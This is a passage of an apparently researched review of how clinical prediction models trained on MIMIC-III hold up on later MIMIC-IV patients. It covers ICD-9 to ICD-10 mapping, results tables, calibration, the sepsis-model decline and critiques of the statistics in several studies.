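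- **New ICU:** ICU admissions that are not in MIMIC-III, mostly from 2013 to 2019. These have both new marks and new years.
- **Outside ICU:** hospital admissions that never involved intensive care.

As with Pike's date filter, a returning patient can be in both the training data and the new ICU set.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

Hospitals code diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The Boston hospital switched from the ninth revision (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) in October 2015, as *AI Gone Astray* (2022) reports, although Grundmann and colleagues write that ICD-10 codes first appear in MIMIC-IV in 2012 or 2013. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, also lists the new codes for use from October 2015 in its *ICD-10 Files & News Archive*. The data fit the later date, since 58% of MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes are ICD-9.

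ICD-10 has about 70,000 diagnosis codes and 72,000 procedure codes, compared with about 14,500 and fewer than 4,000 in ICD-9. Official tables called the General Equivalence Mappings link the two systems in both directions. Under the guiding principle in HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, a mapping can go from specific to general but can't add detail the original lacks. For example, ICD-10 has separate codes for a laceration of the right renal artery and of the left, and both map back to ICD-9 code 902.41, injury to renal artery. Mapping forward from 902.41 can't recover which side was injured or whether the injury was a laceration.

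Mapping ICD-10 codes back to ICD-9 therefore loses detail but usually gives a single result. Grundmann and colleagues found that 83% to 88% of ICD-10 diagnosis codes have a single approximate translation into ICD-9, depending on how many digits they keep. From ICD-9 to ICD-10, the range is 51% to 65%. They mapped all the ICD-10 codes back to ICD-9, since a frozen MIMIC-III model can only output ICD-9 labels.

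Five common codes account for 62% of the diagnosis cases that the tables can't settle. One is F32.9, a single episode of major depression, unspecified. It can become 296.20, which has the same title, or 311, "depressive disorder, not elsewhere classified". Cutting the codes to three digits doesn't help, because 296 and 311 are still different labels. Suppose a researcher always picks 296, but the hospital's coders used to write 311 for such patients. A model that learned from their coding would predict 311 and be marked wrong twice, with a false positive for 311 and a false negative for 296.

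CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) shows seven ICD-9 codes, 010.90 to 010.96, for primary respiratory tuberculosis, which is A15.7 in ICD-10. The seven codes differ only in how the laboratory confirmed the infection, so shortening them to three digits turns them all into 010 and removes the ambiguity.

Some ICD-10 codes correspond to two ICD-9 codes. Severe sepsis with septic shock, for example, is R65.21 in ICD-10 but 995.92 and 785.52 in ICD-9, so the number of codes for the same illness can depend on the ICD version.

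Grundmann and colleagues dropped every test note with at least one code they couldn't resolve automatically. This excluded any patient with an ICD-10 code for unspecified depression, and it was more likely to exclude patients with many diagnoses.

### Results on each test set

All figures are AUROCs.

| Model and task | MIMIC-III test | Same notes | All ICU | New ICU | Outside ICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
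| ProtoPatient, diagnoses | 0.861 | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| ProtoPatient, procedures | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.872 | 0.862 |
| CORe, diagnoses | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.831 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| CORe, diagnoses ICD+ | 0.832 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.783 |
| CORe, procedures | 0.877 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
| CORe, procedures ICD+ | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.853 |
| CORe, length of stay | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.697 | 0.596 |
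| CORe, death | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| PubMedBERT, diagnoses | 0.836 | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.826 | 0.798 |
| PubMedBERT, diagnoses ICD+ | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.777 |
| PubMedBERT, procedures | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.831 |
| PubMedBERT, procedures ICD+ | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.856 |
| PubMedBERT, length of stay | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.590 |
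| PubMedBERT, death | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.862 | 0.842 | 0.847 |

Most of the changes on new ICU patients are small. ProtoPatient's diagnosis predictions are the exception, with a loss of 0.099.

In its four code rows, PubMedBERT unexpectedly scores higher on new ICU admissions than on all ICU admissions, although the full set includes notes it trained on. CORe scores lower on new admissions on every task, and so does PubMedBERT on length of stay and death. The two columns may have been swapped for those four rows. If so, PubMedBERT's score on diagnoses fell by 0.028 for new ICU admissions, not 0.010.

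### Changed text or changed labels

The admissions in the "same notes" column date from 2008–2012, when the hospital used ICD-9, so code mapping can't have affected them. On diagnoses, CORe lost 0.020 on these notes and another 0.017 on the new ICU patients, while ProtoPatient lost 0.067 and another 0.032. More than half of each model's loss was therefore present before it was tested on new patients.

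Grundmann and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the change in privacy marks, because they suspect that ProtoPatient had come to rely on specific keywords, including the old marks. MIMIC-III replaces a name with a bracketed tag that gives the kind of detail removed and a number, while MIMIC-IV replaces every removed detail with three underscores. The explanation is plausible, but ProtoPatient's score for predicting procedures rose by 0.010 on notes with the new marks, and it's hard to see why the change would hurt one task and not the other.

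The two columns also cover somewhat different patients. The matched set has no notes from before 2008, and its patients average 13.2 diagnoses, compared with 11.3 in the full test set. Scoring each model on the MIMIC-III text of the matched notes would remove this difference, but Grundmann and colleagues report MIMIC-III scores only for the full test set.

The format of the de-identification tags seems to matter little when it stays the same. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared three ways of handling the tags before training: giving them their own symbols, letting them be split into fragments, and replacing them with realistic made-up details. Scores on a separate clinical language task were 0.800, 0.803 and 0.802. The comparison didn't measure how a model trained on one format performs on another.

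*Revisiting Clinical Outcome Prediction for MIMIC-IV* (Röhr, Figueroa and colleagues, 2024) reports 396 words per admission note in MIMIC-III and 496 in MIMIC-IV's ICU notes, although the MIMIC-IV notes have fewer sentences. Many notes exceed the 512 tokens (words or word fragments) that models like CORe can read, so the models miss the end. Grundmann and colleagues found that the social history section is often missing from MIMIC-IV notes.

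Grundmann and colleagues split the new ICU patients by coding system to measure how much the new labels lowered scores. ProtoPatient's diagnosis score was 0.771 on notes with original ICD-9 codes and 0.770 on notes with codes mapped back from ICD-10. Its procedure score was 0.896 on the first group and 0.859 on the second. The new labels therefore account for almost none of the drop in its diagnosis score, but they may have lowered its procedure score by up to 0.037. That difference also includes the effects of other changes, because the ICD-10 patients came later and the two groups don't have the same set of codes.

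CORe has no usable comparison because the paper's ICD-9 scores for it are identical to its scores outside the ICU on all four code tasks, which is probably a copying error. Its scores on the mapped notes, 0.797 for diagnoses and 0.871 for procedures, are close to its scores for new ICU patients as a whole.

Grundmann and colleagues conclude that mapping has no large negative effect. That holds for the notes they kept, but their scores leave out the hardest cases to map, including patients with depression, whom a hospital could not exclude. Even a correct mapping also doesn't undo changes in how coders work. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites a study of Medicare inpatients in which the recorded frequency of some conditions changed as soon as the new codes arrived, ranging from a fall of 8.9% for cardiac arrhythmias to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses.

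It also isn't clear how much of the diagnosis loss is decay, because new ICU patients average almost 16 diagnoses and may be harder to predict. Röhr and colleagues retrained CORe on MIMIC-IV and got 0.781 for diagnoses and 0.854 for procedures, both below the frozen model's scores on new ICU patients. But the retrained model predicted ICD-10 codes, which included 2,956 procedure labels, up from 711 in MIMIC-III, and only about 40% of the ICU notes had ICD-10 codes. Nobody has yet compared an old and a new model on the same notes with the same labels.

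### Length of stay and death

These two tasks don't depend on ICD codes, but length of stay has its own labelling problem. The average stay is 10 days in the MIMIC-III test set and 3.2 days among new ICU patients. The ICU figures probably count days in the ICU, while the models were trained to predict days in the hospital. Grundmann and colleagues conclude that newer patients stay for less time, which is less likely because the average for all ICU admissions is only 3.1 days. Roughly 40% or more of those admissions are also in MIMIC-III, where the matched test notes average 9 days, so the overall average would be about 3.6 days even if every other stay had lasted no time at all. Röhr and colleagues deliberately switched from hospital days to ICU days, and 70% of their MIMIC-IV stays fell into the shortest class, compared with 13% in MIMIC-III.

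Both models' AUROCs for length of stay fall below 0.60 outside the ICU. CORe still identifies short stays reasonably well there, but rarely identifies long ones.

CORe's mortality results show that a model's predictions can change while its AUROC stays stable. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the MIMIC-III test set and 0.828 on new ICU patients. We can calculate from its precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) and recall (the share of real deaths it predicted) that it predicted death for 13% of the MIMIC-III patients and 8% of the new ones, while actual mortality fell only from 10.4% to 9.6%. Its recall fell from 47% to 37%. The model ranked the new patients about as well as the old ones, but its scores had fallen relative to the threshold for predicting death.

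CORe's AUROC was even higher outside the ICU, at 0.848, where only 0.72% of patients died. Among 10,000 such patients, CORe would flag about 340 as likely to die, including 23 of the 72 who died.

The mortality scores also need caution because doctors write discharge summaries after the outcome is known, and hints of it can survive in the "admission" sections. The original benchmark removed notes that matched certain phrases. When Röhr and colleagues applied the same filter to MIMIC-IV, PubMedBERT scored suspiciously well. They found leftover wording such as "passed" and "cessation", and dropped the task. A frozen model would benefit only from hints that also appeared in its MIMIC-III training data, but those could still make its performance look more stable than it is.

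### Later work on notes from both releases

In *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, Polisetty and Godavarthi (2026) did compare models trained on the old and new releases using the same later notes, though for a different task. The task is to classify whether one event in a discharge summary came before, after or on the same day as another, or whether the order can't be determined. They trained six language models on each release and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the four answers.

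On MIMIC-IV, the models trained on MIMIC-III scored between 0.944 and 0.961, and those trained on MIMIC-IV scored between 0.963 and 0.973. Each MIMIC-III model scored 0.008 to 0.028 lower than its MIMIC-IV counterpart. One further round of training on MIMIC-IV notes eliminated this difference for five of the six models. Even without this extra training, the MIMIC-III models scored higher on MIMIC-IV than on their own MIMIC-III test notes, so comparing only their scores across the two periods would have made them appear to improve over time.

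This was an easy test. Polisetty and Godavarthi first deleted the MIMIC-III privacy tags, which removed one of the main differences between the releases. They don't describe excluding patients who appear in both. Rules produced the reference answers from dates in the text, and a physician who checked 200 of them agreed with 160. A model can do well by learning these rules, which don't change over time as medical practice does.

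*Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) avoids mapping ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10, since only 24% have an exact match. Its model uses the written description of each code, so it can train on ICD-9 and ICD-10 notes together. It assigns codes from the full discharge summary rather than predicting them at admission. Adding the older ICD-9 notes from both releases raised F1 on rare ICD-10 codes from 0.084 to 0.107. F1 on rare ICD-9 codes rose more, from 0.072 to 0.109, but Liu and Nguyen couldn't identify patients shared between the releases, and duplicates may have inflated that gain. The ICD-10 result is more reliable, because those codes exist only in MIMIC-IV and only one patient in the ICD-10 test set also appeared among that release's ICD-9 notes.

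## Numerical models trained on MIMIC-III and tested on patients admitted after 2012

The Boston hospital's ICUs kept MetaVision after 2012, so a model trained on MIMIC-III's MetaVision patients can be tested on later ones without a change of bedside system. The studies below also combine item codes into clinical variables, which avoids most of the loss that raw codes caused in 2008. Their frozen models rank post-2012 patients well, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.88 for in-hospital death. It is less clear whether the relation between the measurements and death stayed the same.

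### Latest values, trajectories and measurement patterns

Pike predicted death in the hospital from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay, for adults who stayed at least that long. It trained models on 12,518 CareVue patients and tested them on 7,762 later MetaVision patients. It then tested models trained on those MetaVision patients on 21,682 MIMIC-IV patients from 2013 onward. The MetaVision models had no further tuning or refitting. Pike also tested them on 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in eICU, a public database of intensive care stays across the United States.

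The four groups are similar in age and death rate. The median age is 66 or 67 in each, and the death rate is 13.8% for CareVue, 12.9% for MetaVision, 13.7% for MIMIC-IV and 12.3% for eICU.

Pike wanted to know which kinds of information carry over to new patients, so the models came in versions with more and more inputs. Three of them matter most:

- Latest values (42 inputs): mainly the most recent reading of each measurement, plus urine output and whether the patient was on a ventilator.
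- Trajectories (326 inputs): all of the above, plus summaries of how abnormal the readings were over the 48 hours, which way they were heading and how much they varied.
- Measurement patterns (510 inputs): all of the above, plus how often staff took each measurement and when.

Suppose a patient's last blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, was 2.5. The first version has only that number. The second also has the fall from 7 over the previous two days. The third adds that staff measured lactate nine times, most recently an hour ago. The testing pattern can itself be informative because doctors tend to order more tests for patients they are worried about.

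Pike left the Glasgow coma scale out of every version because MIMIC and eICU code it differently. Leaving it out also removes one likely source of problems at the 2008 changeover.

The table shows the results for the MetaVision models, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Test patients | Inputs | AUROC | Log loss | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Latest values | 0.849 | 0.298 | 0.27 | 1.18 |
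| MIMIC-IV | Trajectories | 0.870 | 0.284 | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| MIMIC-IV | Measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.279 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| eICU | Latest values | 0.790 | 0.309 | −0.08 | 1.02 |
| eICU | Trajectories | 0.819 | 0.294 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| eICU | Measurement patterns | 0.818 | 0.295 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

Predicting the average risk for every MIMIC-IV patient would produce a log loss of 0.400, so the latest values alone account for most of the improvement. Adding trajectories lowered log loss by a further 0.014, and adding measurement patterns lowered it by another 0.006. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. A still larger version with 915 inputs brought little further improvement.

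For the change from CareVue to MetaVision, the article reports only "a similar pattern", and the figures are in an online archive. It also gives no AUROC for held-out MetaVision patients, and no score for a model trained on recent patients and tested on the same MIMIC-IV stays. An AUROC of 0.876 is good for a frozen model, but without either comparison we can't tell how much performance the model lost, if any.

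### Risks that were too moderate

All three slopes in MIMIC-IV are above 1, which means the predicted risks were too moderate. Pike probably estimated the intercept and slope together, since the intercept rises almost exactly in step with the slope across the three versions. On that reading, the numbers for the measurement-pattern model translate as follows:

| Predicted risk | Corresponding observed risk |
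|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 13% | 13% |
| 50% | 61% |

The model's predicted risks are about right near the average, but too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients. If Pike instead fixed the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, an intercept of 0.47 would mean that the predicted odds of death were too low overall by a factor of about 1.6.

The models' predictions may have been too moderate from the start, rather than becoming so through drift. Methods that keep a model from memorizing its training data often pull its predictions towards the average. The article gives no slope for held-out MetaVision patients, so we can't tell whether the error was already present in them. The change in the death rate explains little, because a rise from 12.9% to 13.7% would by itself move the intercept by only 0.07. Whatever the cause, recalibration can correct this kind of error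 without retraining the model.

The table also shows that better ranking did not always come with better calibration. Ranking was worst for the latest-values model on eICU patients, yet its calibration slope there was close to the ideal of 1. In MIMIC-IV, adding trajectories improved the ranking but moved the slope further from 1.

### Why measurement patterns did not help at other hospitals

In eICU, trajectories lowered log loss by 0.014, about as much as in MIMIC-IV. Measurement patterns raised it by 0.001, with an interval that includes zero. When Pike weighted every hospital equally, the patterns raised log loss by 0.003, a small but statistically clear increase.

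Results for individual hospitals were similar. Among the 79 eICU hospitals that each had at least 100 patients, including at least 20 who died and 20 who survived, trajectories helped in 91% and measurement patterns in 57%. When Pike retrained the models on 30 resampled versions of the MetaVision data, trajectories improved the eICU results all 30 times and measurement patterns improved them 11 times.

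A blood pressure that has been falling for six hours is a bad sign in any hospital, but the number of lactate tests depends on who orders them and why. If doctors in Boston repeated the test mainly when they were worried, a model trained there would associate many tests with high risk. Another hospital might repeat the test every six hours for everyone by protocol. The same count would not indicate higher risk there, and the model would overestimate the risk of ordinary patients. The Boston hospital's habits after 2012 apparently stayed similar enough for the patterns to remain useful.

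Measurement patterns are informative in eICU hospitals too. When Pike trained models on eICU data, the patterns lowered log loss by 0.004 at hospitals held out from training. They also lowered it when those models were tested on Boston patients, by 0.005 for MetaVision patients and 0.004 for MIMIC-IV patients.

The number of training patients doesn't explain the difference. The eICU-trained models still benefited from measurement patterns when tested in Boston after Pike cut their training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the MetaVision group. Adding the MIMIC-IV patients to the MetaVision group nearly quadrupled the Boston training set, but the patterns still gave no clear benefit when the models were tested on eICU.

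Pike's explanation is that a model trained on data from many hospitals can learn what their ordering habits have in common. That seems right to me as far as these results go, but eICU also differs from MIMIC in its patients, treatments and definitions, and the study can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the variety of hospitals.

### When staff measure less, or at other times

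A hospital can also change how it records data. In 2004, for example, staff in Boston suddenly began to record one blood pressure item far more often. To see how much such changes could matter, Pike deleted readings from eICU records and reran the MetaVision models on what was left.

In one experiment, Pike kept about a quarter of each patient's readings, either picked at random or spread through the 48 hours, with the same number kept each way. Compared with random picking, spreading them out lowered log loss by 0.043 for the measurement-pattern model and by 0.007 for the trajectory model. In another, Pike compared deleting the final 12 hours of readings with deleting equally many at random. Deleting the final hours raised log loss by 0.032 for the measurement-pattern model and by 0.007 for the trajectory model.

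The patterns had improved log loss in MIMIC-IV by only 0.006, and a change in the timing of measurements could worsen it by several times that amount. However, the deletions were artificial and also removed information about the patient's condition. Real staff would be unlikely to stop measuring the sickest patients.

Pike then tested fixes on models trained within eICU. Measurement patterns no longer improved predictions when half of the readings were removed, and they made predictions worse when three quarters were removed. Retraining on records reduced in the same way restored an advantage of about 0.004 in both cases. However, the retrained models performed worse on complete records, where log loss rose by 0.018 for the pattern model retrained on records with only a quarter of their readings.

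Recalibration helped less. It recovered part of the advantage when half of the readings remained, but Pike detected no recovery when only a quarter remained. After the loss of the final 12 hours, the recalibrated pattern model was still worse than the trajectory model by 0.008. This kind of recalibration stretches and shifts the predicted risks without changing the order of patients, so it can't correct ranking errors caused by missing measurements.

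### Unused concepts inside a frozen model

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, examined the internal workings of a frozen model as well as its scores. They trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict death in the hospital from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data on 135 clinical variables. Its AUROC was 0.861 on MIMIC-III test patients and 0.864 on MIMIC-IV patients from the 2014–2016 and 2017–2019 year groups. The MIMIC-III test set had roughly 800 deaths, so a difference of 0.003 could easily be due to chance.

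The model receives each measurement as a numbered range rather than an exact value. The researchers kept the MIMIC-III boundaries for the later patients, so a given heart rate fell into the same range in both datasets. Three of the 135 variables don't exist in MIMIC-IV, and the model received no values for them.

Restricting the year groups removes the admissions that both releases share. Yeo and colleagues write that it also removes all patient overlap, but a patient treated before 2008 who did not return until 2014 or later could still be in both the training and the test data.

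To study how the model works internally, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's internal activity from a limited number of reusable parts, which they call concepts. Each of the 1,280 concepts involves a few variables and certain periods within the 48 hours. One combines low carbon dioxide in the blood with a strongly negative base excess, both signs of severe acidosis. Patients in whom this concept was active had 5.5 times the odds of death.

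Only 26 concepts were never selected for any MIMIC-III patient, while 440 were never selected for any of the later patients. The researchers conclude that some concepts are specific to MIMIC-III.

That may be partly true, but the two counts aren't comparable. The MIMIC-III count matches the one for all 28,626 stays, including those used to learn the concepts, and the training method revives concepts that fall out of use. The paper doesn't give the number of later stays that the figure of 440 is based on, and some of its other transfer results use samples of 500. A concept that occurs in one stay in 1,000 would appear in about 29 of the 28,626 stays, but a sample of 500 would miss it 61% of the time.

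The number of concepts selected in at least 1% of stays rose from 479 to 500, so most of the unused concepts were probably already rare. Counting unused concepts in equally large groups of held-out MIMIC-III patients and later patients would settle this.

Another of the paper's tests is more suggestive of change. The researchers identified the most influential measurements using integrated gradients, a standard method for estimating how much each input affects a prediction. They replaced these measurements with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable and recorded how far the prediction moved. The average effect was 0.086 for MIMIC-III patients and 0.045 for the later ones. It was 0.070 for a model trained and tested on MIMIC-IV, so MIMIC-IV data alone doesn't seem to explain the lower figure. But when the researchers chose measurements by the model's attention weights instead,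 the effect was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.100 for MIMIC-III patients and 0.097 for the later ones.

Testing the frozen model and the MIMIC-IV-trained model on the same held-out stays from 2014–2019 would show directly whether the frozen model had lost any accuracy.

### Waveforms and transfer from eICU

In *Actionwave*, Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026) used raw bedside waveforms, such as the electrocardiogram and the arterial pressure trace. They adapted small transformers trained on MIMIC-III to predict five outcomes in MIMIC-IV, including kidney injury and failing circulation. Each time, they adapted the model on a fifth of the patients and tested it on the rest.

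| What the researchers trained on MIMIC-IV | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| A new output stage only | 0.585 |
| The last block and a new output stage | 0.580 |
| The whole network, starting from the MIMIC-III model | 0.568 |
| The whole network, starting from random values | 0.561 |

Versions that kept more of the old model did better, which would suggest that what it had learned from earlier patients was still useful, but the evidence is thin. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports only 8 to 30 patients with the outcome per task in its MIMIC-IV groups. In *Actionwave*, resampling the patients moved the AUROC of the comparison model, a logistic regression on ordinary records, by about 0.04 or 0.05 for a single outcome, more than the whole spread in the table. That model averaged 0.622, better than any of the waveform models.

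Peng and colleagues also state that they haven't checked whether any patients appear in both releases, and that they had already inspected these MIMIC-IV patients in the earlier work. Because every version was trained on MIMIC-IV patients, none of the scores measures how a model's performance changes over time without retraining.

*ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen model, but trained it on eICU. The model forecasts whether vital signs will cross their average level and updates the forecast every hour. In MIMIC-IV, giving the model more of a patient's record improved its forecasts in eight of nine settings, by 0.025 to 0.114 in AUROC. The model clearly beat a forecast based on the patient's last measured value in only one of the nine. MIMIC-III appears only in earlier analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. The eICU patients were treated in 2014 and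 2015, so a test on MIMIC-III uses earlier patients as well as a different hospital, and can't show how a model performs on later patients.

### How the relation can change while AUROC stays the same

In the hypothetical ICU, 800 patients have a 5% risk of death and 200 have a 40% risk. A new treatment that halves everyone's odds of dying would lower these risks to 2.6% and 25%, which is concept drift for every patient. A frozen model would still predict 5% and 40%, or 120 deaths in total, when only about 70 would occur. Its AUROC would be 0.77 both before and after the treatment, because the high-risk patients would still be more likely to die.

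AUROC can also miss a serious change that affects few patients. If Yeo and colleagues' model began giving worthless scores to 2% of patients, its AUROC would fall by less than 0.01, about as much as it could fall by chance in a test set of that size.

Checking the inputs doesn't close this gap. *AutoAdapt* includes a measure of how far the inputs have shifted, which depends on how well a simple classifier can tell old patients from new ones. If $A$ is the classifier's AUROC, the measure is

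$$\Delta = 2\,\left|A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

$\Delta$ is 0 when the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. It is calculated without outcomes, so a hospital could compute it for new patients before knowing who survived. For the same reason, it can reveal covariate shift but not concept drift. In the ICU with the new treatment, patients' measurements on admission are the same as before, so $\Delta$ would be close to 0 even though almost every predicted risk would be wrong.

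Detecting concept drift requires outcomes from the new period. A calibration check would immediately reveal the treatment effect, because the model predicts far too many deaths. A change in which measurements matter is harder to detect without comparing the model with one trained on recent data.

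## Models tested by year group from 2008 to 2019

When a model is trained on MIMIC-IV's earliest patients and tested on patients through 2019, the data span the hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015, but not the bedside-system change of 2008. *AI Gone Astray*, a 2022 study by three MIT researchers and a reporter from the health news outlet STAT, used the anchor-year groups to track sepsis models across the switch in codes.

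### Sepsis models trained on patients from 2008–2010

The team wanted to know how the performance of two commercial sepsis alarms, one from the medical software company Epic Systems and one from Dascena, would change over time. Neither company publishes its model, so the researchers built substitutes from the known lists of inputs. The Dascena substitute uses age and six vital signs. The Epic substitute uses more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication orders, catheters and nine chronic conditions identified by ICD codes.

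The cohort has about 50,000 patients over 15. It includes only each patient's first ICU stay, and only if the stay lasted between 24 hours and 10 days. The models receive up to 24 hours of data, ending six hours before sepsis begins. For patients who never developed sepsis, the researchers used a random time as the onset.

They trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes the hourly data in order, on part of the 2008–2010 group. Without retraining them, they tested both models on the rest of that group and on everyone in the three later groups. For comparison with Nestor and colleagues' results, they also predicted ICU stays of at least three days and deaths in the ICU, using raw bedside measurements from the first 24 hours. All figures are AUROCs.

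| Outcome and inputs | Model | Year-agnostic | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Dascena inputs | RNN | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Sepsis, Dascena inputs | Logistic | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |
| Sepsis, Epic inputs | RNN | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Sepsis, Epic inputs | Logistic | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
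| Sepsis, Epic inputs without ICD codes | RNN | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Sepsis, Epic inputs without ICD codes | Logistic | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Long ICU stay | RNN | 0.658 | 0.661 | 0.635 | 0.623 | 0.564 |
| Long ICU stay | Logistic | 0.601 | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.549 |
| Death in the ICU | RNN | 0.830 | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| Death in the ICU | Logistic | 0.680 | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.690 |

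The score of the RNN with Epic's inputs fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is barely better than guessing. The score of the RNN that used only age and vital signs fell by 0.016.

### Columns that were empty during training

When the researchers retrained the Epic versions without the nine diagnosis inputs, the RNN's loss over the decade shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. The logistic regression's loss hardly changed, at 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them. The codes therefore explain the RNN's steep decline, but not the slower decline of the other models.

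In 2017–2019, the RNN trained on 2008–2010 data scored 0.146 lower with ICD codes than without them. *AI Gone Astray* attributes this to the models being trained only on ICD-9 codes, which left them unable to use ICD-10 codes. That can't be the whole explanation, because losing the information in the codes should have lowered the score by only about 0.004. In the year-agnostic split, where the RNN could learn both versions, it scored 0.787 with codes and 0.783 without. The codes must therefore also have pushed the RNN's predictions for 2017–2019 in the wrong direction.

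The supplement's list of inputs suggests how, because it defines five of the nine conditions (diabetes, hypertension, heart failure, chronic lung disease and chronic kidney disease) by ICD-10 codes alone. While the hospital used ICD-9, those columns would have contained 0 for every patient, including those who had the conditions. After the change to ICD-10 in October 2015, they would have contained 1 for a large share of patients.

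The RNN applies batch normalization to such inputs, subtracting each column's training average and dividing by its spread. A column that never varied in training has a spread close to zero, so a 1 can turn into a number in the hundreds, which the network multiplies by weights it had no data to learn. A logistic regression without this step would be much less affected. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the fact that the RNN collapsed and the logistic regression didn't. If it is right, listing the ICD-9 codes for all nine conditions might have prevented much of the study's most quoted result.

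A working sepsis alarm couldn't have used a stay's ICD codes anyway, because coders assign them after the patient leaves.

### A label that depends on when staff take samples

Most of the decline in the models without diagnosis codes came in the 2017–2019 group, after the switch. The researchers traced a second change to the sepsis label. The label requires a worsening organ-failure score near the time of a "suspicion of infection", meaning that staff ordered antibiotics and a microbiology sample at around the same time. Antibiotic use stayed much the same, but staff took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, mainly during the day. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission.

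Between the first and last year groups, the number of blood cultures fell by 16%, while the number of screens for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%, from 39,086 to 5,657. Hospitals often screen for MRSA routinely. If the label counts those screens, a change in testing policy could have caused concept drift, because a patient on antibiotics could have met the definition of suspected infection in 2009 but not in 2018, with the same illness and readings.

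The later onset also gives the models more data. Because the readings stop six hours before onset, sepsis at 9 hours leaves three hours of readings and sepsis at 12 hours leaves six. The researchers filled the missing hours with zeros, so a model could have learned to associate short records with sepsis. That clue would have become weaker as onsets moved later.

Clinical staff told the team that new hospital acquisitions and partnerships had changed the mix of patients and perhaps sampling habits. The study doesn't separate these causes. It also has no model trained on recent patients and tested on the same later group, so some of the decline may be because the later patients were harder to rank.

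The difference between the long-stay and mortality results is harder to explain by a change in inputs, because both tasks use the same measurements from the first 24 hours. For long stays, the RNN lost 0.097 and the logistic regression lost 0.071. For deaths, the RNN gained 0.032 and the logistic regression lost 0.006. Length of stay depends on discharge practice and free beds as well as on illness, so it may have drifted more. In MIMIC-III, the losses were larger for deaths than for long stays, but the item codes had changed there.

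### A map of yearly distributions

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, asked whether changes in the data alone could show when a model's performance would change. They describe MIMIC-IV as covering over 40,000 patients, but they analysed 239,246 hospital admissions, of which 2.91% ended in death. The 61 inputs are demographic details and ICD codes for diagnoses and procedures. The ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes are grouped together into broad chapters.

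Their method, information-geometric temporal projection, turns each year into a point on a map:

1. Compress the 61 inputs into three numbers per admission. These three keep 15% of the variation in the data.
2. For each year, estimate how that year's admissions are spread over the three-dimensional space.
3. Measure how much each pair of years differs, which gives 66 distances for 12 years.
4. Place 12 points so that the distances between them match those measurements as closely as possible, much as one could redraw a map of cities from a table of the distances between them.

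A clustering program then divides the points into two groups. It put 2008–2014 in one and 2015–2019 in the other.

The researchers made a second map from model performance. They trained a random forest on each year's admissions and tested it on all 12 years, then did the same with gradient boosting, another method built from decision trees. Models did best on years from the same side of the ICD switch as their training year. Clustering the years by the random forest's recall gave two groups, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019.

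The two maps disagree only about 2014. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a match at least this unlikely if the two groupings were unrelated:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{6}\binom{6}{1}}{\binom{12}{7}} = \frac{12}{792} \approx 0.015$$

Fernández-Narro and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the agreement between the maps, which match on 11 of 12 years. This corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Their other p-values are 0.02 or 0.03, except for 0.08 for gradient boosting's recall under one clustering method. A p-value of 0.03 would fit agreement on 10 years, and 0.08 would fit agreement on nine.

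These p-values overstate the evidence for an association. Fisher's test treats the years as interchangeable, but they come in order, so anything that changes once splits them into an early block and a late block. With the data's break fixed after 2014, the break in performance could fall in any of 11 places, five of which would give p below 0.05. An unrelated change in performance at a random time would therefore appear significantly associated with the data's break almost half the time. If both breaks fell at random, this would happen about a quarter of the time, far above the test's intended limit of 5%.

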